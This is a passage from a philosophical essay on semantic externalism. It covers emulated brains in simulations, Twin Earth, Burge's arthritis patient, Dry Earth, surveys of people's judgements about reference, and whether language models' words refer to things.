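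Chalmers has a partial answer to this example. He distinguishes where a brain is from where the person is, so the person might be in a seaport even though the brain is in Arizona. But the distinction does not help with beliefs that are not about the thinker's location. If the simulated world has no deserts and its inhabitants believe that there are no deserts anywhere, they seem to be wrong, because the Sonoran Desert exists outside the simulation.

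One could instead say that all such words depend on material without our noticing, so that "desert" in the simulation refers only to deserts made of bits. Hanley calls this proposal global structuralism and finds that it works only if the outside world is not itself a simulation. If it is, the deserts in both worlds are made of bits, and the simulated inhabitants' word "desert" again refers to both.

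Hanley's point is about knowledge, but it also affects what the emulated brain is thinking about. Astronomers say that it rains methane on Saturn's moon Titan, so "rain" does not require water. If anything that behaves like rain counts as rain, then simulated rain is rain, and the emulated brain's word covers both the rain in its own town and the rain outside the computer. If rain must be a physical liquid, the emulated brain uses the word for something else. Most of the literature discusses "water", and the comparison that follows treats "rain" as meaning falling water, so that its reference depends on the environment just as the reference of "water" does.

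### What "rain" refers to in five cases

If the emulated brain has always lived in the simulated town and has no causal link to real rain, Putnam's first premise implies that it cannot refer to real rain. Of his three candidates for what "rain" refers to in the town, the features of the program fit best with what the inhabitants would say. They can believe that it rained last night while everyone was asleep, and the program may have kept the storm going when it affected nobody's experience. If "rain" referred to experiences or to the signals that cause them, rain that nobody perceived would be impossible. The features of the program are also the candidate closest to Chalmers's virtual rain.

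Putnam's vat world arose by cosmic coincidence, but any simulated town that people build will have designers. Programmers who have experienced real rain will design its weather, so a causal chain will run from that rain through them to the emulated brain. A purely causal theory does not determine which link in the chain the word "rain" refers to. Chalmers holds that it makes no difference whether someone designed the computation as a simulation, which favours virtual rain as the referent. This seems right if the inhabitants learned the word from one another while pointing at their own puddles. It is less clear if the programmers taught them to speak or filled the town library with human books.

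Thomas Nagel complained that Putnam's argument offers little comfort, because it leaves the vat-dweller unable even to think the truth about its own condition. Chalmers thinks the limitation is less severe. "Matrix" in his general sense is a neutral word, so the emulated brain can correctly think that its town is part of a computer simulation that somebody built. It can presumably also wonder whether there is something like rain outside the simulation, but only under a description.

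Now suppose that technicians scanned the brain of Nora, who had lived in Leeds for forty years, and yesterday started the emulation in the same simulated town. The emulated Nora looks at the same window and also thinks that it is raining. If she is like the man in Las Vegas, her thought is about the rain in Leeds and elsewhere on Earth, and it is false because no water is falling where she thinks she is. Her neighbour, looking at the same drops, expresses a true thought in the same words.

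The emulated Nora may not be like the man in Las Vegas, because he is the same man as before with a new source of experience, whereas she did not exist until yesterday. In that respect she resembles Chalmers's newly created woman, who has apparent memories but no past. But real rain helped produce the emulated Nora's memories, through the original Nora's brain and the scanner. If a name can keep its reference when it passes from one speaker to the next, as Kripke argued, it seems reasonable that it can also do so when it passes from a brain to a copy. A duplicate that arose by chance, such as Davidson's Swampman, would have no such history.

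If the emulated Nora stays in the town for thirty years, the answer probably changes. Tyler Burge, in *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988), discussed a person who moves between Earth and a twin of it without realising, staying in each place long enough to acquire the concepts that people use there. Philosophers call this slow switching. Like Oscar after his overnight flight, the traveller at first still refers to H2O by "water". After decades of drinking XYZ and talking about it with the locals, he would ordinarily be thinking about XYZ, without ever having noticed a change. By the same reasoning, the emulated Nora's "rain" comes to refer to virtual rain, and her thought at the window, which was false on her first day, is now true.

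Nobody has given a principled date for the switch. Chalmers's remark about the world in which someone has lived "most of my life" suggests forty years for Nora, but he does not offer it as a rule, and it would be a strange one for an emulation that might run a hundred times faster than a brain. For a long period, her word may refer partly to each kind of rain, or not definitely to either. If she exchanged letters with people in Leeds throughout, and meant by "rain" whatever they meant, the switch might never happen. Content seems to outlast exposure to its cause, as sunburn does, but new exposure can eventually replace it.

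Paul Boghossian's *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989) uses slow switching to question whether externalists can explain how people know their own thoughts. Suppose someone tells the emulated Nora everything about her move except the date. She can't say whether her thought about rain on a particular evening concerned real or virtual rain. She has forgotten nothing since then, so it seems that she didn't know at the time either. The externalist's usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Davidson and Sydney Shoemaker, is that whatever fixes the content of her thought "it is raining" also fixes the content of her thought "I believe it is raining", so the two always match. This gives her a kind of knowledge of her present thoughts, but she still couldn't tell that they differ from her old ones. She also remembers that it rained at her wedding in Leeds, and if "rain"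 in her thoughts now always referred to virtual rain, this true memory would have become false. Perhaps her memories keep their old content while her new thoughts acquire a new one.

In the fourth case, engineers connect an emulated brain to real cameras and microphones on a roof in Leeds instead of to a simulated town. It has never had any other input. This brain can refer to real rain, and its thought that it is raining is true when rain is falling on the roof, even if the computer is in a dry, windowless building in another country. Chalmers argues that a mind's immediate surroundings may not affect whether most of its beliefs are true, and that what matters is what its inputs and outputs connect it to. He says that if minds were outside space, as Descartes thought, an angel could look at someone's mind and see that no sun was shining on it, but the person might still be out in the sunshine.

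An emulated brain connected to cameras can think about real rain even though it receives only signals, just as a biological brain can with signals from an optic nerve. But what it thinks about also depends on the history of the connection. If engineers had secretly switched the brain from a simulated town to the cameras this morning, its word "rain" would still refer to virtual rain for the moment, and its thought "it is raining" would be false during a real downpour.

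In the final case, the emulated brain has no input. If it is a copy of Nora, it resembles someone who has lost all her senses, and Nora's past contact with rain can still give its thoughts their content. An emulated brain that has never had any input is a harder case.

### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2023) argues that a being with no senses could think. He calls such beings pure thinkers. They have never been able to sense anything, including their own bodies, and they have no mental images. The idea goes back to the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created fully formed and floating in space, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they do not touch. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm that he existed. Chalmers points out that the floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he could see and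 feel if someone uncovered his eyes or moved his limbs.

Chalmers's own argument starts with a system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The description has no apparent contradiction. Chalmers holds that if we can coherently conceive of something, we should accept that it is possible unless something defeats the inference. The inference would fail here if research revealed that thinking has a hidden nature that involves sensing, but he finds no good candidate for such a nature. Some psychologists and philosophers hold that all concepts have a sensory basis, but the evidence about human mathematical concepts is mostly against them, and evidence about humans would not rule out a different kind of thinker anyway.

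Externalism does not clearly defeat the inference. Chalmers distinguishes a weak version, on which some thoughts depend on relations to the environment, from a strong version, on which all do. Putnam's examples support only the weak version. Burge's examples show that almost any concept can depend on the environment when a person defers to other speakers, but not that a solitary thinker's concept of two must. Twin Earth gives no reason to think that the thought that two and two make four would be about something else if the rivers contained XYZ.

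A pure thinker could therefore think about numbers, logic, itself and its own thinking. It could also think that something causes its thoughts, or that there are quantities related by certain laws. Chalmers describes it as largely a structuralist thinker about the world outside minds, because it could grasp how things might be arranged without any acquaintance with what they are like.

He admits that it could not fully grasp red, loud or painful, nor perhaps walking or dancing, and that it could never think "that one" about an object in front of it. It arguably could not think about Barack Obama, because it would have no causal connection with him. Chalmers says something similar about water. The pure thinker might form the idea of a substance with certain characteristics, which would serve some of the purposes of the concept of water, but not all. The same limit applies to rain, since rain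 is falling water.

The argument infers that something is possible from the fact that it is conceivable, and many philosophers distrust that inference. Even if the argument succeeds, it may not apply to an emulated human brain. Chalmers thinks a human born without any senses would very likely never develop the ability to think. Presumably an emulated brain that grew up without input wouldn't either, so it would have no thoughts to interpret. To have the activity of someone thinking about rain, it would have to start with an adult's organisation, by design or by chance. If it started that way by chance, it would be like the coat that has always hung in the cupboard, with the right causal topology but no history of contact with rain, real or simulated. By Chalmers's standards it could still do arithmetic, but it would have no ordinary concept of rain.

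### Missing content and different content

The lifelong inhabitant of the simulated town has either different content or no content, depending on what a word for a kind presupposes. On the externalist theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls presuppositional, someone who uses such a word assumes that the things she applies it to share some underlying structure. If they do not, the word is true of nothing and she has an illusion of content, meaning that she seems to herself to have a thought but does not. On holistic theories, the word can still refer to something despite this mistake. If all cats turned out to be robots, for example, "cat" would have referred to robots all along.

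Presuppositional and holist theories can agree about a detailed simulation. One set of rules governs all the simulated water, from the clouds to the puddles, and if computational structure counts as structure, the presupposition is true. The inhabitant's thought then has different content from ours. The theories can disagree when the simulation is crude. Suppose that one routine draws the drops on the window, an unrelated one fills the rivers and a third dampens the coats, and that what they produce has only its appearance in common. A presuppositional theorist should then say that the inhabitant's "rain" refers to nothing, like "phlogiston". A holist can say that it refers to the whole mixed collection. Chalmers is closer to the holist here, because he accepts simulations without molecules.

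Philosophers who think that content is entirely internal would say that the inhabitant and a person in Leeds have the same thought. Chalmers partly agrees. He holds that the two thoughts differ in wide content but share a narrow content, roughly that the watery-looking stuff is falling. Searle would say that neither the inhabitant nor the emulated brain connected to the cameras has any content of its own, because both run on programs.

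So most externalists who allow that an emulated brain can think at all should say that a lifelong inhabitant of a well-made simulation has thoughts about its own world. It lacks thoughts about ours, except under descriptions, much as Oscar lacked thoughts about XYZ. The strongest case for missing content is a brain that has never had any input, but on Chalmers's view even that brain could still think, though not about rain, water or Obama.

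## Whether a change in content changes understanding

On most externalist accounts, someone who has always lived in the simulated town thinks about virtual rain, while someone in Leeds thinks about falling water. It is tempting to conclude that they must also differ in understanding. The argument would run like this:

1. The content of a word or thought depends partly on the thinker's relations to an environment.
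2. To understand a word or thought is to grasp its content.
3. So understanding depends partly on the thinker's relations to an environment.

### What people understand and whether they understand

The conclusion could mean that the environment affects what a person understands by a word, whether she understands anything by it, or how well she understands it. The premises support only the claim about what she understands. To understand a word at all, a person only has to grasp its content, whatever it is.

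Someone who accepts everything in Putnam's essay can say that Oscar and his counterpart understand their words equally well and differ only in what they understand by them. In the same way, two people with identical keys may open different front doors because the locks differ, though neither has a firmer hold on her key. This view of Oscar and his counterpart fits how philosophers usually describe externalism. Martí, in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, calls it the view that facts "beyond the cognitive grasp of a competent speaker" can help to determine what her word refers to. If the speaker is already competent and these facts are beyond her grasp, they are presumably not what makes her competent.

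Still, the two men may differ in what they understand. Putnam described them as having the same thoughts, but Burge argues in *Other Bodies* (1982) that they do not. He first considers Alfred, who looks at an apple and believes that it is wholesome. If someone had put an identical-looking apple with a rotten core in its place, Alfred's belief would have been false, but he would have been thinking in the same way about a different apple. If "water" worked like "this apple", Oscar and his counterpart would also be thinking in the same way about different things.

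Burge denies that "water" works like "here", which refers to a new place whenever the speaker travels. An English speaker who lands on Twin Earth and calls a stream of XYZ "water" has made a mistake. The difference also affects beliefs that are not about any particular sample. Suppose XYZ contains no oxygen and someone tells both men "Water lacks oxygen". If they believe it, Oscar acquires a false belief and his counterpart a true one. A reviewer of Burge's collection *Foundations of Mind* says that, for Burge, meanings are in the head, although external reality partly determines which meanings they are. On this view, Oscar's counterpart understands his own word but not ours, because his language has no translation for it.

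Internalists reject the first premise. Farkas (2003), in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?*, discusses another of Burge's examples, in which a man she calls Sebastian sees small shadows on a wall and never tries to distinguish them from cracks. In an alternative situation, strange optical laws prevent visible shadows, and cracks cause the same experiences. Burge says that Sebastian acquires the concept of a shadow in the first situation and of a crack in the second. Farkas says that he acquires the same concept in both, and that it covers shadows and cracks. Otherwise, she argues, any accidental feature of the things we learn from could enter our concepts. Someone who had only seen cold, recent cracks would have a concept that excluded warm, old ones, even though the difference had never mattered to them.

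An externalist can reply that the case of water is different. Putnam's speaker wants "water" to apply to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, so the liquid's composition matters to him even though he cannot detect it. Sebastian has no comparable interest in what causes the marks on the wall. But if the environment's influence depends on an intention that Oscar and his counterpart share, it is even harder to see why they should differ in how well they understand.

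### Burge's arthritis patient

The second premise identifies understanding with grasping content. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the Mental*, describes a patient who has a concept he does not fully understand. The patient has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, including that it causes stiff joints. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

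Next, Burge imagines that the patient has the same physical history and experiences, and hears the same words, but lives in a community where "arthritis" also covers various other rheumatoid ailments. The patient's use of the word for the ailment in his thigh is correct there. Burge supposes that none of the patient's other words means arthritis either, and concludes that he lacks some, and probably all, of the beliefs about arthritis that he has in the actual case. The contents of his beliefs have changed because other people use a word differently. Michael McKinsey grants that these descriptions of the patient's beliefs seem true, but questions whether they show that content depends on the social environment.

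If Burge is right, a person can have a thought without fully understanding its content. He regards the patient's incomplete understanding as normal. *Entendimento incompleto e racionalidade* (Silva Filho, 2011) quotes Burge's later recollection that he arrived at the thought experiments partly by noticing how many words he used without fully understanding them. The second premise therefore needs qualifying, because a person can have a concept and grasp it badly. Likewise, even if a theory of reference implies that a language model's word "arthritis" refers to arthritis, the model might understand very little about the disease.

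Unlike Twin Earth, the arthritis case supports the conclusion that how well someone understands a word can depend on their community. The patient misunderstands the word "arthritis" in the actual community. In the imagined one, his use matches the dictionary definition, so he does not misunderstand the word, although his brain is the same. In the earlier notation, if U measures how well he understands the word, then f(T, E₁) differs from f(T, E₂).

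The difference comes from the standard by which we judge the patient. A woman who drives on the left is driving correctly in Leeds and incorrectly in Lyon, though her skill may be the same in both places. The patient can likewise make the same distinctions and draw the same inferences in either community. His understanding depends on the community much as the truth of a belief depends on the facts, a kind of dependence Searle deliberately set aside. The dependence is real, but it does not suggest that a system with no understanding could acquire some by joining a community.

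Donald Davidson did not accept even this much. As Silva Filho explains, Davidson thought we should interpret a speaker as he wants to be interpreted, and not hold him to what others normally mean. On this approach, the patient could mean the same thing by "arthritis" in both communities and understand it perfectly well. Davidson also worried that if other people's habits fix the content of our thoughts, we could often be wrong about what we think. But the patient's reaction to the doctor counts against Davidson's interpretation. He gives up his claim, as if he had meant the same disease as the doctor, rather than protesting that he was using the word in his own way.

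Other critics accept that content depends on other people but give incomplete understanding a smaller role. Sarah Sawyer argues that social externalism does not need incomplete understanding, because what matters is that the thing a concept refers to helps make it the concept it is. Jessica Brown thinks incomplete understanding must have limits, because we rely on reflection to make our beliefs more coherent, and we could hardly do that if we understood too little of what we believed.

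### Dry Earth

None of these people is like the coat in the cupboard, which has the same fibres as a wet coat but has never touched any liquid. The closest case in the literature is Dry Earth, a planet whose inhabitants are our exact duplicates, if we again ignore the water in their bodies. They seem to see rivers and lakes, and a clear liquid seems to come out of their taps, but these are illusions, and the planet has no such liquid.

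Paul Boghossian and Gabriel Segal each used Dry Earth to argue against externalism, and Korman's *What Externalists Should Say About Dry Earth* (2006) replies to both. Segal asks what the word "water" applies to when Dry Earth's inhabitants use it. It might apply to anything with the right superficial features, such as being clear and drinkable. Segal finds this the natural answer but thinks it is ad hoc for an externalist, who says that our own word applies only to liquids with the right chemistry. The alternative, that the word could not have been true of anything, strikes Segal as counterintuitive.

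Korman answers that externalism is a theory about natural kinds, such as water, whose actual samples all share a distinctive physical constitution. It says nothing about words that fail to pick out such a kind. To find out how those words work, he suggests that we consider what we would say if we turned out to be wrong about our own world. His own judgements support three rules:

- If water turns out to have a uniform composition, "water" applies only to samples with that composition.
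- If the composition turns out to vary wildly from one river or ocean to the next, "water" applies to anything with the right superficial features.
- If there turns out never to have been any water, "water" applies to anything with the features that people believed water to have.

Korman supports the last rule with a story. Suppose we have been hallucinating water all along, the hallucination fades, and years later a liquid with all the features we had expected begins to rain down. It seems right to call this liquid water. The inhabitants of Dry Earth are our duplicates, so they have the same intentions about their word "water", and these intentions make it apply to anything watery. If someone instead judges that the new liquid would not be water, the same reasoning implies that the inhabitants' word could not apply to anything, and Segal's complaint that this is counterintuitive loses its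 force. Korman thinks externalists can accept either result.

Boghossian argues that the concept the inhabitants express by "water" must be either simple or built from other concepts, such as *clear*, *drinkable* and *liquid*. If it is simple, he thinks externalists cannot say what it applies to. If it is complex while ours is simple, the environment has changed a concept's structure, which he considers impossible. Korman replies that a simple concept can apply to anything watery, or to nothing. He also argues that the environment can affect structure. A man might hear "H2O" as "aichtuwo" and take it for an ordinary name for water. Because he defers to chemists, his word expresses a complex concept. In a community where the experts attached no separate meaning to the letters and the number, his duplicate's word would express a simple one.

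Whichever answer is correct, the inhabitants of Dry Earth still seem to understand their word. We likewise understand "unicorn" and "phlogiston", which refer to nothing, and we can explain what the world would have to be like for there to be unicorns. Only theories that allow illusions of content, such as presuppositional theories, imply that the inhabitants seem to have thoughts about water but have none. On that view, f(T, E₀) would differ from f(T, E₁) in the most important way, because the inhabitants would understand nothing by the word. Externalists can hold this view, but Korman's reply shows that they don't have to.

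In a footnote, Korman describes a difference in understanding. Suppose that our concept of water is simple, that the concept held by the inhabitants of Dry Earth is complex, and that fully understanding a concept requires being in a position to know whether it is simple or complex. We know that water has a uniform composition, so we can work out that our concept is simple. The inhabitants of Dry Earth wrongly think theirs is simple too, so they do not fully understand it. Two people with the same brain then differ in how well they understand because their environments differ. But Korman does not share the judgement that the Dry Earth concept is complex. The example also treats full understanding as requiring a kind of knowledge, and Chalmers already accepts that knowledge depends on the environment.

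Burge's view would allow that some people on such a planet could have our concept of water. In *Other Bodies*, he says that a man who knows little chemistry and has never encountered water or another speaker could not have it, because nothing would distinguish his concept from a concept of XYZ. But if a whole community shared the illusion and its chemists analysed the supposed liquid as H2O, their talk might be enough. Chemists have sometimes formed a concept of a substance before anyone found a sample. A thinker may therefore need a relation to something outside himself, but not contact with the substance.

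### The two-component view

The two-component view accounts for most of these cases by dividing content into an internal part and a part that the environment supplies. Oscar and his counterpart have the same narrow content but different wide content. If understanding a word consists in having the right narrow content, they understand it equally well, and so do their duplicates on Dry Earth. The emulated brain in the simulated town would also have everything understanding requires, provided that running on a computer is no obstacle.

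Part of the appeal of narrow content comes from psychology. Crawford (2003), in *Relational Properties, Causal Powers and Psychological Laws*, sets out an argument that Fodor made famous. Psychological laws explain behaviour by the causal powers of mental states. In Fodor's view, these powers depend only on the brain, so exact duplicates must have the same ones. Wide content classifies Oscar and his counterpart differently, even though both will drink what is in the glass. Psychologists therefore seem to need a kind of content that the two men share, which Daniel Dennett called the "organismic contribution" to belief.

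The main objection to narrow content is that nobody has said what it is. To state the content of a thought we have to use words, and our words have wide content. "Oscar and his counterpart both think that water is wet" is false, because only Oscar thinks about water. "They both think that watery stuff is wet" sounds better, but the meanings of "stuff" and "wet" may also depend on the environment, as Chalmers himself says about "metre". Fodor treated narrow content as a rule that yields a thought once an environment is given, and he admitted in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that it cannot be expressed.

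Other defenders, including Ned Block, identify the internal component with a word's role in reasoning. This is easier to describe, since one can list the conclusions a person would draw from "it is raining". But no two people draw exactly the same conclusions, so if every inference counts, no two people share a concept. If only some count, defenders have to say which. Fodor and Ernest Lepore also asked what connects the two components, role and reference. If they are independent, nothing seems to prevent a sentence from having the role of "four is a prime number" while being true if and only if water is wet.

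Crawford thinks we can explain why the two men are alike without appealing to narrow content. He offers two rough laws. If someone sees a liquid that looks like water, she comes to believe that it is called "water". If she is thirsty and wants not to be, she drinks a liquid that she believes is called "water". Both laws apply to Oscar and his counterpart, and also to two strangers with quite different brains. The laws involve relations between people, liquids and words, so the similarity does not have to be purely internal. A thing's causal powers also do not always depend only on what is inside it. Crawford borrows Fodor's example of a rock that follows an elliptical orbit because it is a planet. An identical rock somewhere else might not move that way.

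Crawford's account shows that the two men's equal understanding does not prove that understanding is internal. They might understand equally well because both are suitably related to a watery liquid and to a community that calls it "water". The inhabitants of Dry Earth are a better test because they lack the liquid. Most of us would probably still say that they understand their word, which favours the two-component view over the view that understanding requires contact with the liquid. But they also have a community, so the case does not show that a brain on its own would be enough for understanding.

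### Connecting words with words and with things

Some of the disagreement comes from treating the understanding of a word as a single ability. In *Lexical Competence* (1997), Diego Marconi distinguished inferential competence from referential competence. Inferential competence is the ability to connect words with other words, as when someone defines "rain", paraphrases a sentence about it or concludes that the streets will be wet. Referential competence is the ability to connect words with things, as when someone looks out of the window and says that it is raining, or fetches an umbrella when asked.

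A speaker's word can refer to something even if the speaker has little referential competence with it, meaning little ability to recognise what it refers to. Putnam's word "elm" referred to elms, although he could not tell an elm from a beech. He could still reason that elms are trees and that trees have roots. Someone else might recognise elms at a glance but know almost nothing else about them. In ordinary conversation we would say that both people partly understand the word, and we would have no reason to decide which of them really understands it.

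Oscar and his counterpart share both abilities. Each can point to the liquid in his own sink, and each would make the same mistake if somebody secretly swapped their drinks. Wide content can therefore differ without any difference in competence. Competence can also change while content stays the same. If Putnam had taken a botany course, he would have gained referential competence, but his word "elm" would still have referred to the same trees.

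Because referential competence is an ability, a person can have it without exercising it. A botanist in a dark room still has the ability to recognise elms. But it is an ability to deal with certain things by certain means, such as eyes or instruments. A system with no way to receive information about the weather cannot tell whether it is raining, however well it reasons about rain. If it gains access to a rain gauge, it may acquire a limited referential ability, such as reporting how much rain has fallen in one garden. This seems a bigger change in understanding than exchanging H2O for XYZ, which leaves everyone's abilities as they were.

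### Understanding why

Understanding a word is also different from understanding why something happens. An eighteenth-century chemist might have said that wood burns by releasing phlogiston. He understood the theory, and he understood the word "phlogiston" as well as anyone could. But he did not understand why wood burns, because it does not release phlogiston. On many philosophical accounts, a person understands why something happens only if she grasps a correct explanation.

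If understanding why something happened requires a correct explanation, then people who are internally identical can differ in what they understand. A woman in Leeds sees a wet street and explains that it rained overnight. Her duplicate in another city sees an identical street and gives the same explanation, but the water there came from a burst main. Only the woman in Leeds understands why her street is wet. This conclusion needs no theory of content, because it follows from the requirement that the explanation be correct. Similarly, someone can know that there is milk in the fridge only if there is milk in it.

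Some philosophers weaken the requirement. Catherine Elgin points out that scientists understand the behaviour of gases partly through the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another, though no real gas is like that. She concludes that understanding can include falsehoods if they help us to grasp how things are. Even on her view, the phlogiston theory would have to be near enough to the facts in the right respects, so whether it provides understanding still depends partly on the world.

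An inhabitant of the simulated town who says the puddles come from last night's rain may be right about her virtual puddles and understand why they are there. If she adds that they dry up because molecules escape into the air, she is right only if the designer simulated molecules. She and a person in Leeds with the same brain may both understand every word of this explanation, but if the program simply removes the puddles after an hour, only the person in Leeds understands why the puddles around her disappear.

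### Surveys of the underlying judgements

All these arguments rely on judgements about unusual cases. In David Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 58 per cent of the philosophers who answered the question on mental content accepted or leaned towards externalism, compared with about 26 per cent for internalism. The question did not cover understanding.

*Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style* (2004), by Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, reports a study of how students interpret names. In stories based on one of Kripke's, a man called John knows only that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact, somebody called Schmidt did the work and Gödel stole the manuscript. The students were asked whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the man who made the discovery or the man who stole it. Kripke's theory, in which a chain of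 speakers connects a name to its bearer, implies that he is talking about the thief. The analysis covered 31 students at Rutgers University in New Jersey and 41 at the University of Hong Kong. Each answered two such questions and received a point for each answer that agreed with Kripke. The mean score was 1.13 at Rutgers and 0.63 in Hong Kong. A second pair of stories, about the biblical Jonah, produced no significant difference between the groups.

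These were small samples of students, but a later meta-analysis by Noah van Dongen and colleagues, which combined the original study with attempts to repeat it, supported a difference between the cultures. Answers also varied within each group, which is just as much a problem for anyone who treats a philosopher's reaction as obvious. The Rutgers students gave Kripke's answer only a little more than half the time.

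Tobia, Newman and Knobe tested the Twin Earth thought experiment in *Water is and is not H2O* (2020). For the conference version, they recruited 600 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each person read one story about something that lacked the hidden structure of gold, a tiger or water, such as water's chemical composition. For some participants it resembled the real thing, and for others it looked and behaved differently. Participants then chose between three statements: that it belonged to the kind, that it did not, or that it did in one sense but ultimately did not in another. They analyzed the answers of the 391 people who correctly answered two questions about the story.

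| Story | Belongs in one sense but not in another | Belongs | Does not belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, same appearance | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger, same appearance | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water, same appearance | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Gold, different appearance | 19% | 11% | 69% |
| Tiger, different appearance | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Water, different appearance | 15% | 4% | 81% |

Only a quarter of those who read the standard story about water gave Putnam's answer. Far fewer people chose the mixed statement when the appearance was different as well, which suggests that they didn't choose it just because it sounded balanced. A more serious weakness is that about a third of the participants failed the comprehension questions and were excluded.

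In a second experiment, Tobia and colleagues asked 182 people to rate their agreement with two statements separately, from 1 to 7. When the appearance was the same, mean agreement was 4.73 for the statement that the thing belonged to the kind in a sense, and 4.39 for the statement that ultimately, in a sense, it did not, both just above the midpoint. These averages could come from people who mildly agreed with both statements, or partly from people who strongly favoured one or the other, so the forced choice is better evidence that individuals feel pulled both ways. In a further experiment, hidden structure influenced people's answers more in a scientific context.

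Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä reported three more experiments in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019). They also found that ordinary speakers give weight to both appearance and underlying nature. But the speakers' judgements came in degrees, according to how similar a new sample was to familiar ones. Tobia and colleagues propose a different pattern, in which something can fully meet one standard for being water and completely fail another.

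The two-standards proposal gives the two-component view some support. If "water" has a sense that depends on appearance, Oscar and his counterpart share that sense, and we can state its content roughly as "clear, drinkable liquid". That would partly answer the complaint that nobody has said what narrow content is. But it would not help with "elm", because Putnam had no description that separated elms from beeches. A standard based on appearance can also depend on relations, since how a liquid looks and tastes depends partly on the perceiver. The graded judgements in *Reports from Twin Earth* fit a single standard that combines several features at least as well as they fit two components.

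Surveys of this kind record people's initial responses to a story. People may revise those responses when they see what follows from them, and they may use a word differently from how they say it should be used. The survey questions were also about what a name refers to or what counts as water, so the answers don't test the inference from content to understanding. That would require asking whether Oscar's counterpart understands his word as well as Oscar does, and whether someone on Dry Earth understands it at all. Even if nearly everyone said yes to both, they would be judging people with human brains, and Searle never doubted that such people can understand.

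## Whether language models borrow reference from human writers

A language model trained only on text has had no contact with rain, so many people conclude that its word "rain" cannot be about rain, however fluently the model uses it. The best-known argument for this conclusion is a 2020 thought experiment by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller about a superintelligent octopus. As the philosopher Steffen Koch explains in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, the octopus learns English by eavesdropping on people who live on land. It may come to imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly, but Bender and Koller say it still would not know what the word means, because it has never been on land and cannot connect the word with coconuts. They think a language model is in the same position, since statistics about where words occur do not connect the words with anything else.

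The octopus lacks what Marconi called referential competence, but that does not settle whether the word "coconut" in one of its messages would be about coconuts. Putnam could not recognise an elm, yet his word "elm" was about elms. Externalists have mostly attacked a stronger argument: reference cannot come from the forms of words alone, a model has only forms, and therefore nothing it prints refers to anything.

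### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two occurrences of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the first, ants wander in the sand at a picnic and their tracks spell the sentence by chance. In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends it in a text message. The ants have not said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

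The only sentence Luke has ever read about Peano wrongly says that Peano proved incompleteness. Luke could not tell Peano from Gödel, and what he believes about Peano is true only of Gödel. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano, because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen call this the word's natural history. Luke doesn't need to know this history, and he is wrong about it, since he thinks it leads back to whoever proved incompleteness.

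Suppose a language model trains on the article Luke read and then prints the same false sentence. Like the model, Luke has never met Peano and could not pick him out, yet he uses "Peano" to refer to him. So these facts alone don't show that the model's word fails to refer. People also wrote the text in the training data and used "Peano" to refer to Peano, whereas the ants made their tracks by accident.

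Mandelkern and Linzen claim to have defeated the argument from form, but not to have proved that models' words refer. They think the remaining question is whether a model belongs to a speech community in the way that Luke does, and they count the ordinary-looking way models converse as some evidence that it does. Their argument concerns what a word stands for, and they set aside whether the model itself refers to Peano. A speaker can use a word to pick out something other than what the word stands for, as when someone sees Smith in the distance, mistakes him for Jones and says "Jones is raking the leaves".

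Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and turns his brainwaves into messages. He gradually learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" and, in time, the sentence about Peano. They expect most people to say that Izzy has managed to refer to Peano. Chalmers doubted that a pure thinker could think about Barack Obama, because nothing would connect it with him. Izzy's screen supplies that kind of connection. But Izzy has a human brain, and we naturally assume that he wants to get out. The example is good evidence that isolation does not prevent reference, but much weaker evidence that a system could refer without wanting or intending anything.

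### Koch's Kripkean argument

Koch tries to show that language models can borrow reference without having intentions. He applies Kripke's account of names to current models and assumes that they have no mental states, which makes his task harder.

On this account, somebody first fixes the reference of a name, either by pointing at its bearer or by describing it. Other people then pass the name on, and each of them can use it to refer to the same bearer without knowing much about him. Kripke added that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she is no longer using it to refer to the emperor.

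If language models cannot intend anything, they seem to fail the condition that a speaker must intend to use a name as others do. Koch replies that people use most names automatically, without renewing any such intention. Once someone has learned a name, he argues, it is enough that she does not decide to use it differently. Something more is needed only when she learns it, to ensure that her later use continues the earlier use. An intention does this in people, and training does it in language models. Developers could build a model that deviated from human usage, but they instead build models to pick up words from texts and go on using them as the texts do.

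Some philosophers prefer a different causal theory, because a name sometimes comes to refer to something new without anyone intending it. Gareth Evans held that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. Evans had beliefs in mind, and Koch suggests that a model's counterpart is its statistical record of the words that occur around the name. That record came from human writers, whose information about Peano came mostly from Peano. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had already recommended adapting theories of reference in this way in 2021, arguing that existing theories contain features peculiar to human beings.

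Koch's difficulty is that training ensures only that a model's words occur in the same sorts of contexts as the writers' words. To show that the model's words refer, he must also claim that words which come from the writers and follow their pattern of use keep the writers' reference. Most of the objections are to this claim or to the theory behind it.

### Water and oxygen

Ostertag argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's natural history is not enough to give it a reference, even when people use it. He starts from the idea that to explain why something is so, we must explain why it is so rather than otherwise. Suppose John has paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. John's syphilis explains why he developed paresis when José and Maryan, who never had syphilis, did not, but it would not explain why he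 developed it when another person with untreated syphilis did not.

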